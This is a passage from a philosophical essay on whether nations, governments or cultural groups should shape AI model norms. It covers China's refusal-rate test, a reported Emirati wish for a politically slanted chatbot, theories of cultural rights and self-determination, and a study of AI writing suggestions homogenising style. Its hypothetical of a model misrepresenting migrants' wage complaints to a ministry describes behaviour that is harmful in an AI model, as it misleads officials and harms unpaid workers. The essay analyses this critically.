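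The government had published a draft in April 2023 and taken comments for a month. The requirement on socialist values stayed, but some others became milder as a result of the comments. For example, the draft required generated content to be true and accurate, whereas the final text requires providers to take effective steps to make it more accurate.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee turned this general duty into a test. Its document lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with violations of the core socialist values. A provider must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 per cent of the first set and at most 5 per cent of the second. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

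The limit on refusals is the more revealing half of the test because the questions a model must be willing to answer include some about China's political system and history. The model therefore has to discuss the political system in a way that upholds the official values, and its provider cannot comply by having it avoid politics altogether.

OpenAI's notices would help little here. They work when a model leaves out a paragraph, because it can name the type of information it omitted. But suppose a model gives five reasons why one-party rule suits China and a single weak sentence about critics of that system. It has mentioned the critics, so it has no specific omission to report. The model could open every political answer by saying that it follows Chinese law, which would be honest but would not tell a user what a balanced answer would contain.

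The Chinese rule has the advantage over the Emirati project of being public. Anyone can read it and every provider has to follow it, so a sceptical user in Shanghai knows to discount what a chatbot tells her about the Party. In the UAE, an unnamed person says the government hoped OpenAI would make its chatbot follow a political line. If OpenAI agreed to this in a private contract, users might never find out. But a public rule can still be a bad one, and a month of public comments had no real chance of removing the socialist values from China's.

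### The Emirati case by Rawls's tests

Rawls's tests of decency cover peaceful aims, basic human rights and real consultation. The UAE's consultative body, the Federal National Council, has forty members. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of them, and an electoral college of citizens chosen by the rulers elects the rest. The council advises and cannot make law by itself. These limits alone need not disqualify the UAE, since Rawls does not require elections.

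The 2013 trial is much harder to reconcile with decency. Officials in a decent society have to answer people who object, and the 2011 petitioners had made a peaceful request. The UAE's part in the war in Yemen from 2015 also raises doubts about whether its aims are peaceful, though it said it was supporting Yemen's recognised government. Rawls has a separate category, "benevolent absolutism", for societies that honour most human rights but deny their members a meaningful role in politics. The UAE seems to fit this category at best, and Rawls does not count such societies among the peoples that others must treat as equals. Its rulers therefore cannot rely on Rawls to claim a chatbot that takes their side.

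Suppose the UAE reformed so that its council consulted every group of citizens, officials replied to petitions, and nobody went to prison for signing one. Suppose also that, after a long debate, most citizens agreed that AI models in their country should present the monarchy favourably. A follower of Rawls would then have to take the demand seriously, as they would Kazanistan's rule about political leaflets.

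Most UAE residents would still have had no part in that debate. Rawls writes that a decent people's law secures human rights for "all members of the people" and imposes moral duties on "all persons within the people's territory". A Nepali builder in Dubai is within the territory, but it is unclear whether he is a member of the people. If he is not a member, the Emiratis can be a decent people without consulting him. If he is, the consultation has to include migrant workers, and citizens would be a minority of those consulted.

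Rawls offers little help with this problem. He imagines a society that people enter by birth and leave by death, and he expects large-scale migration to disappear once every society is at least decent. His list of human rights would still protect the builder from forced labour and wage theft, because those rights do not depend on citizenship, but it would not give him a claim to balanced information.

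### What each resident could accept

Cosmopolitans would put the question to each person the adaptation affects. Three imaginary residents are Hessa, an Emirati civil servant who admires the ruling family; Maryam, an Emirati teacher who would like an elected parliament; and Bikram, a Nepali builder whose employer has not paid him for three months.

All three could accept a ChatGPT that speaks Emirati Arabic and knows local manners. Hessa and Maryam would benefit, and Bikram would lose nothing as long as the model remained equally good in Nepali. This holds whether or not the government is decent. Rawls's theory gives the UAE's rulers no claim to toleration as equals, but Maryam and Hessa may still have a claim to good service in their own dialect, so here the cosmopolitan test offers Emiratis more than Rawls's tests do.

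The global version is harder to judge. Suppose Maryam asks it about the trial of 2013, and it replies that Emirati law prevents it from giving part of the answer. Maryam has good reason to reject the law. But if OpenAI's only alternative is to leave the country, she might well accept that it complies, because she at least learns from the notice that there is something to look up elsewhere. She would no longer accept this if OpenAI could have given the full answer without losing access to the country. She also should not have to accept it if the missing part concerned her safety, and OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information through ChatGPT.

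Whether people could accept a political line in the government's own version of the chatbot depends on how officials use it. If Hessa uses it to draft a minister's speech, nobody has much reason to object, because the audience knows the speech comes from the government and expects it to praise the government.

But suppose her ministry also uses the model to summarise complaints about unpaid wages. The model has learned to describe the state's treatment of foreign workers favourably, so it reports Bikram's case and forty similar ones as isolated delays, and the ministry does not investigate. Bikram has never used the model and does not know it exists. He has lost three months' pay, and it is hard to think of anything he gains from the slant that could justify this to him.

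An Emirati official might reply that Bikram benefits from political stability because his job depends on it. He does, but an accurate summary of wage complaints does not threaten that stability. The official might add that Bikram came to the UAE by choice and can leave. This argument is stronger against Bikram than against Maryam, who would have to give up her own country. Still, agreeing to work under Emirati law does not mean agreeing that the ministry may misunderstand his complaint. He may also have borrowed heavily to pay a recruiter, in which case he cannot afford to go home without his wages.

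In the UAE as it is, a political line that affects people in this way fails both tests. A follower of Rawls objects that the rulers have not properly consulted their own citizens, while a cosmopolitan objects on behalf of Bikram and Maryam. The reforms would remove the first objection and help Maryam somewhat, since she could at least argue against the line and expect a reply. But they would not change Bikram's position, so the cosmopolitan would still object on his behalf.

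Rawls's defenders can narrow this gap by treating long-term residents as members, and they probably should. Rawls makes consultation so important that it is hard to explain why someone who has worked in Dubai for twenty years does not need to be consulted. But if his defenders accept this, the UAE would have to change much more than its treatment of Emirati petitioners to count as decent.

### Whether the government speaks for its people

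Albergotti's source spoke of what "the UAE" hoped for. If the account is right, this was the hope of the government or people close to it, and no report mentions anyone asking Emiratis what they wanted. Many of them may well support the monarchy and be happy for a chatbot to support it too. But the UAE has imprisoned petitioners, so the fact that few people object is poor evidence that they agree.

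In international law, a government normally represents its state if it is in effective control, however it came to power. The UAE's rulers can therefore sign treaties that bind the country. A people's claim to a say over AI norms needs more than effective control, because it is supposed to be made on behalf of the members. They must have authorised it in some way, or at least have had a real chance to oppose it.

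OpenAI has reasons to satisfy the Emirati government that have nothing to do with any such claim. It has to obey Emirati law to operate in the UAE, and the government is a customer. Albergotti reports that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and that Emirati money might prove crucial as OpenAI sought a further $50 billion. The American government also has influence, since it controls exports of the technology. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to work closely with it to determine where the technology could go. Neither Maryam nor Bikram has given any of these parties a mandate.

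The Emirati chatbot is therefore a weak example for cosmopolitans who want to show what happens when peoples get a say. A defender of peoples can condemn the political line as the rulers' demand and still hold that Emiratis are owed a say. But she then has to explain how a developer could tell a people's demands from its rulers', because in practice governments sign the contracts and block services. She abandons Maryam if she accepts whatever a government asks for, but if she insists on genuine authorisation, she must reject the demands of many non-liberal governments.

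Elections make it easier to judge whether a government speaks for its people, but they do not settle the question. OpenAI is also testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. Estonian voters can remove the government that sets this curriculum, so it has a far better claim to speak for them than the UAE's rulers have to speak for Emiratis. But more than a fifth of Estonia's residents speak Russian as their first language, and some of them are not citizens. They may disagree with the majority about how a chatbot should teach the history of the Soviet period, and the education ministry's approval does not show that anyone consulted them.

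A developer that wanted to know what residents think could not rely on the ministry alone. In the UAE, it could publish the planned changes in Arabic, English, Hindi, Nepali and the other languages spoken there, and let residents comment anonymously. If the government refused to allow this, the developer would have good reason to treat the request as the government's rather than the residents'.

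## Cultural membership as a ground for a say

Even when a government asks an AI company for exactly what its people want, the company still needs a reason to grant the request. Liberal nationalists offer one that starts, like the cosmopolitan objection, from concern for individuals. They hold that national membership has moral weight and that liberal principles can accommodate or even require protecting it. Their best-known argument is that people need a culture to be free, so anything that wears down their culture also harms them.

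### Kymlicka on culture and freedom

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka made this argument in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and revised it in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). His main examples were Indigenous peoples and the Québécois, and he wanted to show that anyone who values individual freedom has reason to support special rights for them. Kukathas (2002), in *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, sets out the later version at length. In outline, it runs:

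1. Freedom means choosing how to live, and being able to reconsider the choice.
2. People can choose only among options that they have and that mean something to them. A "societal culture" supplies both the options and their meaning.
3. People have strong ties to their own culture and find it very hard to give up, so access to some other culture is a poor substitute.
4. A minority's culture can decline because the majority outbids the minority for resources or outvotes it on policy. The members did not choose this disadvantage.
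5. Liberal equality calls for correcting disadvantages that people did not choose.
6. Therefore minorities should have rights that protect their access to their culture.

Kymlicka argues that people born into a struggling culture have a claim to help because they did not choose to be born into it. Cosmopolitans should recognise this appeal to unchosen disadvantage, because their own argument about birthplace relies on it.

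Kymlicka (2001), in *Politics in the Vernacular*, defines a societal culture as a territorially concentrated culture centred on a shared language, which people use in schools, the media, the law, the economy and government. Its members may disagree about religion, family life and personal values. If half of Nadia's compatriots left their faith but kept using the same language in class and in court, their societal culture would survive. Kymlicka's argument therefore gives her government no reason to keep her in the faith.

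The argument fits a different kind of case. The Tavi, a hypothetical people of 200,000 within a larger country, have their own schools, local courts and radio station. Ilin, who is 22, could become a teacher, a court clerk or a radio presenter and work in the language she grew up speaking. Then AI tutors and office tools arrive that work well in the majority's language and badly in Tavi. The schools change language so that pupils can use the tutors, and employers follow because school-leavers now write better in the majority's language. Thirty years later, Ilin's daughter speaks Tavi only at home and can't do any of those jobs in Tavi, even though every school and employer made a sensible decision.

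Kymlicka gives immigrants a weaker claim than peoples like the Tavi. He thinks most immigrants chose to move, so their new society owes them fair terms for joining it, but not the means to rebuild the one they left. Kukathas objects that refugees and migrants' children made no such choice. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture Twenty-Five Years On* (2016), Kymlicka adds that self-governing immigrants would in effect colonise part of the state's territory. This may be a good reason to deny immigrants a parliament, but it is no reason to deny Nepali migrants in Dubai a chatbot that speaks good Nepali.

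### Tamir's right and Raz's concern with well-being

The Israeli political theorist Yael Tamir reaches a similar conclusion in *Liberal Nationalism* (1993) from an individual right to culture. She thinks people's right to live in surroundings that are meaningful to them belongs with the other rights that liberals recognise. Kymlicka treats culture as a circumstance people find themselves in, whereas Tamir treats membership as something they can affirm, change or give up. They may also criticise their culture and try to reform it.

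The difference would matter if Joana moved from Lisbon to the Tavi mountains, learned the language and came to think of herself as Tavi. On Tamir's view, she could claim support for her culture much as Ilin could. Kymlicka's argument from equality applies to her less well, because she chose a culture she knew was struggling.

Tamir also relies less on institutions. Perry (2014), in *Autonomy, Culture and Nationality in Will Kymlicka's Liberal Multiculturalism*, quotes her view that nations exist only as long as their members share a feeling of belonging. A people that has lost its schools can still share that feeling.

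Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, cares about how well people's lives go as well as how freely they choose. In Kymlicka's summary, Raz ties people's ability to make good choices among good lives to their access to their culture, its flourishing, and the respect others show it. Suppose a model speaks fluent Tavi but always describes Tavi funerals as a quaint superstition. Ilin has not lost any option, so an argument about options alone gives little reason to object. Raz can say that the model harms her by encouraging others to look down on her people. Kymlicka can argue similarly, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he also holds that a person's self-respect depends on the respect her cultural group receives.

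Raz's concern with good lives also limits what he can support. If a culture leaves girls no option but early marriage, keeping it unchanged does little for their well-being.

### Waldron's cosmopolitan alternative

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied to Kymlicka's first book in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992). Waldron based his picture of the modern self on an essay by the novelist Salman Rushdie. Rushdie was born in Bombay to a Muslim family, went to school in England, and wrote novels in English that draw on India, Islam and London. When Iran's leader called for his death over *The Satanic Verses*, Rushdie defended the book as a celebration of mixture. His life is plainly full of meaningful choices, even though it does not belong to any one culture.

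Waldron accepts that people's options get their meaning from culture but, as Ashcroft (2013) explains in *Culture, Context and Equality*, he denies that they must all get it from the same one. In Waldron's words, "we do not need any single context to structure all our choices." Another of his examples is an American of Irish descent who eats Chinese food and reads the Grimms' fairy tales to her child. She needs stories, roles and ideas to choose from, but they can reach her as fragments from many places.

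People may want their own culture very much without needing it in order to be free. If so, their claim on others is weaker. A strong desire to practise a religion gives people a right to practise it in peace, but does not oblige their neighbours to pay for the church. Waldron thinks a right to culture should work the same way. On this view, an AI company should not stop the Tavi from using their language, but it need not pay to teach its models Tavi.

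Waldron also doubts that anyone can say where one culture ends and another begins, because cultures constantly borrow from each other. If knowing about a foreign story were enough to make it part of a person's culture, each person would have a separate culture, and there would be no group to protect.

Finally, he warns that protecting a culture can freeze it. Cultures change as people trade, move and argue, so anyone who wants to preserve one must choose which version. Suppose a council of elders writes a guide to Tavi weddings, and a developer trains its model on it. According to the guide, the groom's family pays for the feast. Ten years later most couples split the cost, but those who ask the model still read that this is not the Tavi way, and some of them believe it.

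The danger goes beyond out-of-date advice. Waldron remarks that real communities do not come "ready-packaged", and that loyalty to them can consist of old hatreds as much as old customs. Rushdie's own case shows the harm that can follow when people claim the authority to defend a culture against one of its members.

### Kymlicka's reply and what survives

Kymlicka replied in *Multicultural Citizenship* that Waldron had described one varied culture, not a life lived between several. Americans can enjoy the Grimms' tales because translators put them into English and publishers distributed them widely, which made them part of American culture. Someone who borrows a story stays within her culture, just as someone who borrows a French word is still speaking English. Kymlicka also denied that minorities usually want to keep their cultures pure. He wanted to protect a culture's structure while leaving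 its members free to change its character. The Tavi schools would be part of the structure, and the custom of who pays for the feast would be part of the character.

Ashcroft thinks the reply confuses the ways of life a culture provides, such as being a nurse, with the stories it provides that help a person judge them, such as *Cinderella*. A person can take up a way of life only where institutions support it, while a story is available to anyone who has read it. If reading a story makes it part of the reader's culture, Waldron's worry about private cultures returns. If it does not, people can draw meaning from cultures that are not theirs, as Waldron said.

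Perry adds that most people belong to several groups and rely on different ones for different choices. Ilin might look to her church when she thinks about marriage, to other nurses when she thinks about work, and to the Tavi when she votes. Perry also argues that if a societal culture must have working institutions, the definition excludes minorities whose schools and courts the majority has destroyed, and these are the people Kymlicka most wanted to help.

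In his 2016 article, Kymlicka concedes that the link between freedom and a person's own culture is looser than he first claimed. He accepts that there is usually more than one way to respect this link, and that it may not hold for very small cultures or where cultures merge slowly. He also accepts that his distinction between structure and character was imprecise.

Waldron seems to be right about most of what people call culture, but language is the main exception. Someone can take her dinner from China and her bedtime stories from Germany, but she cannot describe a chest pain to a doctor in fragments of six languages. Even the mother in Waldron's example needed the Grimms' tales in English. If Ilin's grandmother speaks only Tavi and the clinic replaces its receptionist with an AI assistant that barely understands it, she loses something that no mixture of foreign materials can replace.

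Kymlicka's argument supports a claim on behalf of people who depend on the Tavi language now, but it gives much less support to a claim that the language must last forever. If each generation speaks a little more of the majority's language and nobody finds the change a burden, the argument gives no reason to stop it.

Kymlicka now relies more on a comparison with what majorities do for themselves. In *Politics in the Vernacular*, he argues that states are not neutral between cultures. The US constitution names no official language, but schools must teach children English, most immigrants must learn it to become citizens, and state borders and admission dates were chosen to give each state an English-speaking majority. He calls such policies nation-building, and asks why minorities like the Tavi should not have the same tools if majorities may use them.

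The comparison carries over to AI only in part. The political theorist Alan Patten compares the language of public services to a font. A text has to be in some font, and choosing one need not imply anything about who belongs together. On Patten's view, minorities have a claim to a proportionate share of spending, but other considerations can easily outweigh it. Kymlicka thinks this view is wrong about states, which choose a language partly to turn their residents into one people. It seems about right for an AI company, which presumably works mainly in English because so much text is in English and so many customers speak it. By Kymlicka's reasoning, then, the Tavi have a weaker claim against the company than against their state. Their claim against the state would be stronger if the government commissioned a national chatbot that taught every child to think of herself as a member of the majority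 nation.

### External protections and internal restrictions

A people that wins control over how models treat its culture could use that control against its own members. To deal with this danger, Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of rights a group might claim. External protections shield the group from the larger society's economic or political decisions, while internal restrictions let the group limit its members' freedom so that dissent does not upset its traditions. He thinks liberals can support external protections that don't let one group dominate another, but should be sceptical of internal restrictions.

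A request for models that work well in Tavi is a request for external protection. Such models would make the Tavi less vulnerable to decisions by a company and a market in which they hardly count, and Ilin could still type in the majority's language if she preferred. Supporters of a rule that assistants in the region must answer *only* in Tavi might also say that they were protecting the language, but the rule would do so by taking that choice away from Ilin.

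Similarly, if a Cree community asks developers not to let strangers generate new versions of its sacred stories for sale, it is protecting itself from outsiders. But the rule restricts a member if it also stops a young Cree woman from asking whether the elders have interpreted a story correctly.

Defaults on family matters are harder to classify. Suppose Ilin asks whether to take a job in the capital, five hours away. By default the model discusses salary, rent and promotion. A Tavi panel would like it to ask first who will look after her grandmother. The panel can fairly say that people far away wrote the present default and that it reflects their idea of what a young woman should consider. If Ilin can tell the model in a sentence to leave her family out of it, the new default protects the Tavi from outside influence with little inconvenience to her. If she can't, it becomes an internal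 restriction, and it comes close to being one if she could change the setting but doesn't know it exists.

A ban on dissenting answers is clearly an internal restriction, though governments often make such bans sound like external protections by describing them as a defence against foreign ideas. In the examples of Nadia and of Daria, the Christian teacher in Kazanistan, a member asks for help with her own plan and the ban stops her from getting it. No foreigner is trying to influence anyone. Rawls might tolerate Kazanistan's rule on political leaflets, but Kymlicka's argument doesn't support it, because he values culture for the choices it makes possible.

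Some liberals are less strict. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh contrasts Kymlicka, who asks minorities to respect basic liberties and equality between the sexes, with Chandran Kukathas, who asks mainly that dissenters be free to leave. The difference matters for assistants that groups run. A Tavi church might offer one that won't discuss leaving the church. As long as Ilin can use another assistant, even Kymlicka might see this as an ordinary exercise of freedom of association.

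### Okin on women inside protected groups

Kymlicka's test is easiest to apply to written rules, but much of what limits people's freedom happens at home. Okin argues in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* that promoting women's equality is in tension with preserving disadvantaged or endangered cultures. Much of a culture concerns marriage, children and housework, so protecting it often means protecting an arrangement between men and women. A group may grant women every formal liberty and still teach its daughters that their brothers' wishes come first. She thinks Kymlicka's test overlooks such restrictions because they are private.

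Okin also warned that a group's spokespeople tend to be its older men, and she wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in any negotiation over group rights. Her advice clearly applies to family defaults. If eight of the Tavi panel's nine members are grandfathers, its view of what Ilin should consider before taking a job may reflect the opinions of grandfathers more than those of the Tavi as a whole.

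A developer can check for part of the problem by sending the model Ilin's question twice, once as coming from a daughter and once as coming from a son, and comparing the answers. If the model raises the grandmother only with the daughter, the default is passing on a restriction, even if the answer is polite. The same check would be worth running on the company's own default, since English texts also carry assumptions about who stays at home.

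This problem can affect men too. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, is puzzled that people so often assume it affects only women, and complains that defenders of cultural rights tell a "sunny liberation story" that leaves out how culture constrains people. If Ilin's brother is gay, he may have as much reason as she does to worry about the panel.

Okin's warning applies to who decides what the model tells a Tavi-speaking woman, not to whether the model should speak Tavi well. If she can ask about contraception in her own language, without going through a relative who speaks the majority language, she gains freedom within her culture.

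### Evidence that AI changes how people write

The case for protection depends on AI being able to erode a culture, and the story of the Tavi schools can't show that it does, because the story is invented. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) ran an experiment on the narrower question of whether an AI writing tool makes Indians write more like Americans.

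The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online, all of whom had always lived in the country where they were born. Each wrote four short texts in English, of at least fifty words. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth asked a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with AI suggestions, while the rest wrote alone. Whenever those with help paused, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, suggested up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing a key.

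| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a classifier identified the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, leave requests only | 82.9% | 60% |
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Indians who wrote about Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
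| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |

The most striking result comes from the leave requests. They contain no dishes or festivals that would reveal whether the writer was Indian or American, so the classifier had to rely on writing style, and it did little better than chance when writers had suggestions. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the change, because suggestions reduced errors by about as much for Americans as for Indians.

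To find out who had moved towards whom, Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who had AI suggestions with Americans who had none, and then did the reverse. Both comparisons showed more similarity than when nobody had help. Both effects were small, but the effect was larger for the Indians (0.22 standard deviations, against 0.12). Some of the difference may reflect how much each group used the tool, since about 53 per cent of the Indians' text came from the model, against 42 per cent of the Americans'. The Americans' writing also became more alike. It may be more accurate to say that both groups moved towards the model's style, and that the Americans were closer to it to begin with.

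The content changed too. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth, which could describe almost any festival. A writer without suggestions described cooking biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, while one with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". The researchers chose these examples, which come from different writers, so they illustrate the change but are weak evidence of its size.

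The model mostly affected how people wrote, and changed their choice of subject much less. Its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas hardly rose. Its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi. Three Indians with suggestions chose sushi and none without did, a difference the researchers consider too small for firm conclusions. Participants knew what they wanted to write about, and accepted only about one suggestion in eight.

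The Indians also benefited from the tool, finishing their texts about a third faster and using a more varied vocabulary. But they had to accept more suggestions than the Americans for a similar gain in speed, and they edited suggestions in slightly more of their texts, which suggests that the tool suited them less well.

None of this shows that a societal culture is declining. The participants wrote a few sentences for pay, in English, with a model that is now more than two years old, and their schools, courts and newspapers were unaffected. Kymlicka could also say that a culture's members are free to change its character, and that writing about Diwali in a new way is such a change. But this reply is more convincing for a writer who drops Laxmi because she no longer believes in her than for one who drops her because the next ten words were already on the screen, since the second writer may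 not have noticed that there was anything to decide.

The result should trouble Waldron as much as Kymlicka. Waldron's cosmopolitan builds a life from varied cultural materials, which people must keep producing. If everyone describes festivals in terms of family, gifts and warmth, a reader in Lisbon has less to borrow from India. So a cosmopolitan who thinks nobody needs to live within a single culture still has reason to want models that do not make all cultures sound alike.

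### How much of a say this supports

A people could use the argument from culture to claim some power to adapt models at home. The case is strongest for language, including dialect, forms of address and the vocabulary of local schools and courts. There is also a reasonable case for letting a people correct how models describe its customs and propose defaults on family matters, as long as each user can find and change those defaults. There is no case for making models refuse to help a member who disagrees. The aim in each case is to give people like Ilin more options.

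Size and vulnerability matter more here than being a people. The Tavi need help because a company can ignore 200,000 potential customers, while Spanish speakers can rely on the market for most of what they want. Iceland is an intermediate case because Icelanders are a majority in their own country and have a state to defend their language, but are a tiny minority of any global model's users. The company can therefore outbid or overlook them, much as a majority can overlook a minority within a country.

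The argument gives peoples less of a say over universal AI norms. Peoples have an interest in a few rules that affect every culture, such as requiring developers to test their models in each language they offer, or requiring writing tools to let users say where they are and whom they are writing for. GPT-4o adapted to India once the text before the cursor mentioned something Indian, so the second rule might easily remove some of the blandness. Peoples with vulnerable languages should have a share in writing such rules. A veto would go too far because it would let one group dominate others, which Kymlicka's account of external protections rules out.

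Even at home, the argument most directly supports good service. If a company's own staff produced excellent Tavi and described Tavi funerals with care, Ilin would have what she needs from the company, whether or not any Tavi had a vote. The reason for involving the Tavi is that they are much more likely to notice the company's mistakes, just as an Indian reader is more likely to notice that an essay on Diwali has left out the goddess. Because customs change, a single round of corrections would soon be out of date, so the Tavi need a continuing role.

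A cosmopolitan can accept all of this because it serves persons and no longer applies when it stops serving them. But many peoples would want to make the decision themselves even if the company would decide just as well. To justify that, they need an argument about who is entitled to govern them.

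## Collective self-determination as a ground for a say

A company could give the Tavi everything the argument from culture supports and still leave them with a complaint. Imagine that its model speaks their language perfectly and describes their funerals with care, and that the Tavi schools use it as a tutor. The company decides that if a pupil mentions that her father hits her, the tutor will alert the national child-protection service at once. This may well be a good rule. It doesn't harm the Tavi language, and Ilin's daughter has as many options as before. But the Tavi have an elected council that has always set such rules for their schools, and its members learned of this one from a parent.

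Their complaint is about who made the rule. Collective self-determination requires freedom from rule by outsiders, even by outsiders who rule well. Philosophers who think good rule by outsiders can still be wrong disagree about why. They mostly had empires and central governments in mind, so it isn't obvious whether their reasons extend to a company.

### Self-rule as a means to well-being

Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz (1990) begin *National Self-Determination* by asking which groups could have a right to govern themselves. Supporters of Tottenham's football club plainly have no such right. Margalit and Raz pick out what they call encompassing groups, whose culture covers many parts of life and shapes the tastes and options of those who grow up in it. Members recognise one another as members, and belonging is important to how they see themselves. Membership depends on who people are, not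 on what they have achieved, and the group is too large for everyone to know everyone else. The Tavi fit this description, as do some religious groups and social classes.

Raz points out that people live better when their culture flourishes and others respect it. This applies to such groups, but it doesn't follow that they should rule themselves. Margalit and Raz reject the argument that self-government is valuable in itself because people need to express their membership in politics, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* attributes it to them. They think a person can fight for her group's interests just as well in a parliament that her group shares with others. They argue instead that groups without self-government often suffer persecution, contempt or neglect, and that the members are best placed to judge whether their group needs independence to avoid this.

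Margalit and Raz defend a right to decide, so a group's decision binds others even if it is a mistake. A group has this right only if it is a substantial majority in the territory and an overwhelming majority of its members want independence. They must want it for the sake of the group's prosperity and self-respect, which rules out a province that breaks away to keep its uranium mines. The new state must also be likely to respect everyone's basic rights. Margalit and Raz add that an impartial tribunal would be a far better judge of which groups should govern themselves, if one existed that could enforce its rulings.

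Margalit and Raz expressly leave aside complaints that multinational companies dominate poor countries, though they think their conclusions are relevant to them. Extended to the tutor, their argument gives the Tavi a claim to the decision if leaving it to the company endangers their prosperity or self-respect. One sensible rule about child protection hardly does that, but a hundred rules made by people who never think about the Tavi might. Margalit and Raz also give weight to how people feel, since a group that wrongly believes it is persecuted suffers many of the same ills as one that is. If most Tavi find it humiliating that a foreign company supervises their schools, that counts in favour of the council, however good the rules are.

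A cosmopolitan can accept nearly all of this, because the argument depends on benefits to individuals. She can also point out that the argument gives the Tavi no ground for a say if they are content with the company's rules and do well under them.

### Nations that answer for their own choices

David Miller's defence of self-determination begins with the claim that nations are ethical communities, whose members have duties to one another that they don't have to outsiders. For example, a Dane may have to pay for another Dane's hip replacement but not for a Peruvian's. Miller thinks the people who have these duties should work out what they require in practice. *Comments on National Self-Determination* (2003), a set of university course notes on his book *On Nationality*, quotes his view that nations should be able to decide "matters that concern primarily their own community".

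Miller also argues that shared nationality creates the trust on which democracy and the welfare state depend. The course notes object that he conflates trust with solidarity, since someone can trust Norwegians to keep their promises without wanting to pay for their pensions. The notes add that people without a common history can come to trust each other by working together on a project.

In his later work, Miller connects self-rule with responsibility, arguing that if a nation makes its own choices, its members should normally bear the consequences. He offers two models of how a large group can be responsible for something. Its members may share aims and an outlook, or they may take part in a cooperative practice, like employees who run their own business, where those who lose a vote still share in the result. In *Miller's models and their applicability to nations*, Ulaş (2011) argues that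 neither model fits nations. As a group grows, its common outlook becomes too vague to explain what it does. Nations also differ from an employee-run business in several relevant ways. For example, an employee can resign much more easily than a citizen can emigrate.

Even if Ulaş is right, the connection between responsibility and control still applies to the Tavi council. Suppose the tutor fails to recognise a beaten child's way of describing what happened, and nobody helps the child. Parents will blame the council, which runs the schools but could not have changed the rule. Either the council should have the power to change the rule or people should stop holding the council responsible, but then Tavi parents would have nobody they can vote out.

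On this account, a company can interfere with self-determination without having any legal authority. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a nation may have a sovereign state and still not be self-determining, because a neighbour it depends on effectively makes its choices. A company could interfere in the same way if it made decisions about important common matters in place of the members. The tutor's reporting rule is such a matter, but the model's default advice on what Ilin should cook for dinner is not.

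### Members as authors of their institutions

In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), the American political theorist Anna Stilz examines why even benevolent foreign rule wrongs people, and asks why it was right to free the colonies. Injustice is an obvious reason in the Congo under King Leopold of Belgium, whose officials took families hostage to make the men collect rubber. But that reason doesn't apply to a reformed colonial regime that protects everyone's basic rights.

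The lack of a vote explains more cases, but not all. Stilz imagines that France overthrew the Libyan dictator Muammar Qaddafi in 2011, annexed the country and gave every Libyan the full rights of a French citizen. Before the annexation, France held a joint referendum in which every Libyan could vote and all votes counted equally, and the supporters of annexation won with French votes. Most people would still think that France had wronged the Libyans.

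Stilz explains this by distinguishing two interests that people have in their institutions. As "takers", they want institutions that treat them well. As "makers", they keep those institutions going by obeying the law, paying taxes, voting and cooperating with officials. If they do this willingly, the institutions are partly their own creation, and it matters to them that these aren't replaced, even by equally good ones from abroad. Stilz gives the example of her own university, where she often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire but would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even to appoint the candidate she preferred.

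She counts Belgians and Canadians as peoples because each group has built a common state, not because of a shared culture or language. On her view, a state's rule is legitimate if it protects basic rights and most of its members actually affirm their cooperation under it. Members must be free to form and express dissenting opinions, since affirmation out of fear or indoctrination has no moral weight. If a group concentrated in one territory still cannot affirm the state after a long time, it has a claim to more autonomy or even independence, which others must weigh against the disadvantages of granting it.

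Miller replies that this account must reduce to one of two others. If a shared culture identifies the people, Stilz is a nationalist. If legitimacy depends on whether people happen to affirm the regime, it rests on their will, and she has trouble explaining why smaller and smaller groups may not opt out. Stilz's answer to the second charge is that a group must already have representative practices and a territory before it can claim anything. This answer helps the Tavi, who have a council, more than it helps a people whose institutions someone else destroyed.

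Stilz's objection to well-run foreign rule has less force against AI companies than one might expect. She quotes a remark attributed to Albert Einstein, that his allegiance to a government was a business matter, like his relationship with a life insurance company. She admits that the objection would be much weaker if most people felt this way about their state. Most people do feel this way about the company that makes their chatbot. Ilin, for example, does not think of the model as something she and her neighbours made, and she would not mind if a better one from another company replaced it.

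The Tavi do, however, make their own schools. They staff them, pay for them and argue about them at council meetings. When the company introduces a tutor with its own rule about reporting parents, it changes an institution that the Tavi sustain together. So Stilz's argument supports a claim over the school, and that claim covers the model only when it is used there.

### Freedom from domination

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues in *Self-determination as non-domination* (2005) that powerful outsiders can control a people without interfering directly, by setting the conditions under which it has to act. For example, the United States seldom interferes in the internal workings of Mexico's government. But because the two economies are closely connected and very unequal, the American government and private organisations based in the United States can limit what Mexico can do.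 In her view, most writers on self-determination wrongly imagine that a people inside a border is free as long as outsiders keep out.

Young's example already includes private organisations, so her account extends to AI companies more easily than the others do. Suppose the national exam board sets questions on the assumption that every pupil has used the tutor. The company has not ordered the Tavi council to do anything, and the council may legally stop using the tutor at any time, but its pupils would then fail their exams. If the company can change the reporting rule next month without asking anyone, it has power over the council, even if it never uses that power badly.

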